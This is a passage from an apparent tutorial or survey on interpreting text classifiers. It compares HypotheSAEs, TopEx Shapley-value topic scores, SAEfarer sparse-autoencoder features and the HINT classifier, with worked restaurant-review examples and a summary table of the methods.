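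A description never matches its feature exactly, so Movva and colleagues work out how much this can matter. They measure a feature's link with the outcome by the separation score, the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature. They then prove that, for any outcome between 0 and 1, the separation scores of the feature and its description differ by at most

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share of texts without the feature)

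Here, recall is how often the described concept is present when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. The result applies directly to p̂, which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose average p̂ is 0.70 in reviews that activate a feature and 0.30 in the rest, a separation of 0.40. If recall is 0.90, precision is 0.85 and about 95% of reviews lack the feature and the concept, δ is 0.15/0.95, or 0.16. The described concept then has a separation of at least 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24. If precision were only 0.60, δ would be 0.42, which is larger than the feature's separation, so the result would not guarantee any separation for the concept.

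Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with BERTopic and two methods that rely more heavily on language models. Each method produced 20 hypotheses about what predicts clicks on headlines, 20 about restaurants' star ratings, and 20 about the party of speakers in the US Congress. A language model then marked which new texts fitted each hypothesis. For HypotheSAEs, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant in a joint regression, compared with 20 to 24 for the other methods. The gap was widest for headlines, where BERTopic had one significant hypothesis.

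They also tested whether the methods could recover known topics. On Wikipedia articles with five target topics, HypotheSAEs reached an F1 score of 0.58 and BERTopic 0.48. On congressional bills, the scores were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.65, and BERTopic's descriptions were closer in wording to the true topics. They did not test LDA. Analyzing the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes with HypotheSAEs, compared with $0.19 and three minutes with BERTopic.

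Hypotheses would be useful to the restaurant chain mainly because they can express an attitude. In the speeches, Democrats use the phrase "oil companies" more often, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether the speaker approves of them. The corresponding hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies or their practices. A "service" topic has the same ambiguity, which a hypothesis such as "describes rude or aggressive staff" removes. Such a hypothesis also makes a good instruction for a rewrite, which can be used to test whether the classifier relies on what the hypothesis describes.

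Some hypotheses will only restate the classifier's task. For example, one of the rival methods produced the hypothesis that low ratings go with disappointment in the dining experience, which is true but uninformative. Comparing the results with those for the true labels is important here too, and only requires running the method again with those labels as the outcome. Movva and colleagues studied outcomes such as clicks and star ratings, so we don't yet know how well the method explains classifiers.

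Confounders are as much of a problem here as they are with topics. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite earlier research on Congress in which talk about national parks predicts a speaker's party. Parks are not a partisan subject, but they predict party because public land is unevenly spread across states. Xu, Liu and Ai extend HypotheSAEs in two ways with variables that the researcher names in advance.

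The first method is to subtract group averages. If the groups are restaurant branches, the analyst subtracts the branch's average from each feature and from p̂, leaving only differences within branches. The analyst also gives small branches extra weight. This helps when the differences of interest are in a small group. In a simulation where the relevant texts were rare in one of the two collections being compared, the method raised the F1 score for recovering the planted differences from 0.23 to 0.53.

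The second is to let each feature have a different coefficient in each group. This is the right choice when an effect changes direction, as with the "time" topic in delivery and dine-in reviews. In a simulation of such reversals, this method raised the F1 score from 0.36 to 0.58, while subtracting averages brought no significant improvement. Xu and colleagues also asked two experts per dataset to rate hypotheses from real data. Hypotheses found only by the new method averaged 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 2.5 for those found only by the old one, but the experts rated only a handful. Xu and colleagues stress that their methods can't identify which variables matter and don't make the hypotheses causal.

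Peng, Movva and colleagues defend this use of sparse autoencoders in *Position*, arguing that despite a series of disappointing results elsewhere, the networks are especially good at finding unknown concepts, though they may be less effective for acting on known ones. The same group developed HypotheSAEs, but their argument fits the chain's situation well. If the analyst already wants to know about service, having a language model mark every review that criticises the staff and comparing p̂ directly is simpler. HypotheSAEs is better when the analyst has no candidate themes, and LDA remains useful when the analyst needs a share for every theme or wants to trace each result back to particular words.

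### Adding up Shapley values by topic

An analyst who can run the classifier on altered texts can use Shapley values to measure how much each word contributes to p̂. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a classifier, the words are the members and the change in p̂ is the winnings. A word's Shapley value is the average change in p̂ from adding that word, across every possible order of adding the words to an empty text.

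Suppose a text has only two words, "cold" and "waiter", and p̂ is 0.2 with neither word, 0.5 with only "cold", 0.3 with only "waiter" and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Change from "cold" | Change from "waiter" |
|---|---|---|
| "cold" first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "waiter" first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the full text and the empty one. A ten-word review has 1,024 subsets of words, and a 100-word review has about 10³⁰, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets or by treating groups of words together. The software also has to replace the missing words with something, and the resulting fragments can confuse a classifier, just as deleting a topic's words can.

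In TopEx, Havaldar and colleagues turn these values into scores for topics. They first give each word w an importance g_w, by averaging its Shapley values over all its occurrences. In their illustration, "tasty" occurs twice, with values of 0.73 and 1.29, so its importance is 1.01. They then add up the words in each topic:

G_t = Σ_w P(topic t | w) · g_w

The weight P(topic t | w) is the probability that an occurrence of the word w belongs to topic t. TopEx calculates it from the topics' word distributions, assuming that all topics are equally common. In the three restaurant topics from the start, "cold" has probability 0.20 in food, 0.10 in service and 0.01 in price. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. TopEx uses these same weights in every review, so food gets about two-thirds of the importance of "cold" even in a review that is mostly about the staff. Weights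 that depend on the review, like LDA's word assignments, would be an easy improvement.

Havaldar and colleagues used 30 LDA topics to compare how DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2 predict five-star ratings on Yelp reviews. They scaled each model's topic scores to sum to one, so an average topic scores about 0.03. Atmosphere, reviewing and entertainment were the three most important topics for both models. The largest differences were in dining, which scored 0.012 higher for DistilRoBERTa, and negativity, which scored 0.012 higher for GPT-2. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may recognise bad reviews by their negative words, while DistilRoBERTa has learned to recognise descriptions typical of five-star meals. That is plausible, but they compared only one trained copy of each model, and two separately trained copies of GPT-2 might also differ by 0.012.

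The scores don't show whether negativity raises or lowers the probability of five stars, because the full method averages absolute values. A word that always adds 0.2 to p̂ gets the same importance as one that adds 0.2 in half the reviews and subtracts 0.2 in the rest. Taking absolute values makes no difference in the "tasty" example, where all the values are positive.

In their appendix, Havaldar and colleagues describe an additive variant that keeps the sign for single reviews. It multiplies each word's signed Shapley value by the topic weights and adds up the results for each topic. For the two-word text, "cold" contributes 0.45 and "waiter" 0.25, which gives 0.31 for food, 0.36 for service and 0.03 for price. The total is still 0.70, so the topics account for the whole change in p̂. However, it takes absolute values again when summarising a topic across reviews.

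The analyst can average both the signed scores and their absolute values. If service has a signed average near zero but a large average absolute score, remarks about service probably raise p̂ in some reviews and lower it in others, which a correlation between topic share and p̂ would not show.

TopEx also avoids some of the confounding that affects the topic method. If a classifier responds only to exclamation marks, the word "waiter" has a Shapley value of zero however often it appears with them, and TopEx keeps punctuation separate from the topics. It doesn't help when a word such as "refund" belongs to the delivery topic, because TopEx then attributes most of the effect to delivery. TopEx is the better choice when the analyst can run the classifier many times and wants to know which themes contain the words the classifier responds to.

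### Features from inside the network

An analyst with access to a classifier's internal activations can look for the themes that the classifier itself represents. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for doing this. In the paper's main example, a BERT classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) at a chosen layer by 768 numbers. Kerrigan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these numbers, with 6,144 features, only eight of which can be active for each token. One feature responds to statistics from sports matches, and another to hostages.

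6,144 features are too many to read one by one, so the tool ranks them by the classifier's behaviour on the articles that activate them. For example, a user can ask for the features with the highest share of technology articles that the classifier mistook for business. The original topic method does not include such a ranking, although an analyst could easily rank topics by errors too. For each feature, the tool also plots the average predicted probability of every class against the feature's activation, much like the binned curve for topics.

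Unlike LDA topics, these features can reflect word order and context, but they are specific to one classifier and can't be used to compare two classifiers. A feature's meaning can also change with how strongly it activates. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but at lower activations it responded to international conflict in general. The rankings treat weak and strong activations alike, which Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

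Five doctoral students who tried the tool liked it overall, but some doubted the quality of the features, and several wanted to see whole articles instead of short extracts. Kerrigan and colleagues say that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A network can represent hostages without using that information in its final answer, so the analyst still has to change the text or the representation, as CausaLM does, to test whether the network uses it. The tool is most useful for finding why a classifier makes a particular kind of mistake.

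### Building topics into the classifier

A chain willing to train a new classifier can choose one with built-in topics. The idea is as old as the topic method. In *Towards Deep Learning Interpretability*, Chai and Li (2019) proposed a network that learns topics for words as part of its representation of a text, and tested it on detecting fake reviews.

HINT, the classifier by Yan and colleagues, gives each sentence a representation of what matters for the label and a set of topic proportions. The network then mixes the label representations of sentences with similar topics, averages the result over the document and predicts a class. In a film review, it can identify one sentence as negative and about the actors' performances, and another as positive and about the soundtrack. Users can also separate praise from criticism within a topic.

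HINT was slightly more accurate than BERT on all three of the paper's datasets: 89.1% against 87.6% on film reviews, 98.4% against 97.5% on Yelp reviews of healthcare, and 95.4% against 94.3% on news. Building topics into a classifier therefore doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, at least compared with a model from 2018. A pipeline that now uses a much stronger language model might still lose some accuracy by switching to built-in topics.

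When Yan and colleagues removed the 60 words that each method ranked most important, accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points for HINT and 2.3 for VMASK, a classifier that highlights single words. Three raters also scored explanations of 100 predictions from 1 to 5. HINT averaged 4.28 for faithfulness to the model and VMASK 4.06, but the raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.37). People also can't see how a network reached its prediction, so they can judge only whether an explanation seems to fit it.

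The topics may matter less to HINT's predictions than the explanations suggest. HINT predicts the label from the other representation, which is trained to differ from the topic one, so the topics affect the result mainly through the mixing of sentences. When Yan and colleagues removed the mixing step, accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points on the film and Yelp reviews and 0.5 on the news articles. The topics therefore seem to be partly a description that accompanies the prediction rather than part of its basis, and testing how much HINT relies on them would still require changing the text.

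More recent work builds classifiers from sparse-autoencoder features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses these features to find signs of AI-written text and shows that classifiers built on these signs are strong. It also presents a way to check the features' descriptions. A language model is given only a feature's description and predicts where in a text the feature will be active. The correlation between the predicted and real activations shows how good the description is.

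A classifier with built-in topics is the better choice when the chain has to explain individual decisions routinely and controls the training.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Unit explained | Direction of effect | Only associational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label Forensics | Labels for generated sentences | A whole label | None for separate themes | Yes |
| ProToMEx | Labels | Combinations of feature values | Yes, by the label in each topic | Yes |
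| Topic method | Confidences | LDA topics | Yes | Yes |
| HypotheSAEs | Confidences or labels | Statements about the text | Yes | Yes |
| TopEx | Confidences for many altered texts | LDA topics, by adding up words | Only in the additive variant, for single reviews | Partly: it tests words, not themes |
| SAEfarer | Internal activations | Features of the network | Yes, for each class | Yes |
| HINT | Training a new classifier | Topics of sentences | Yes, for each sentence | Partly: topics affect how it combines sentences |
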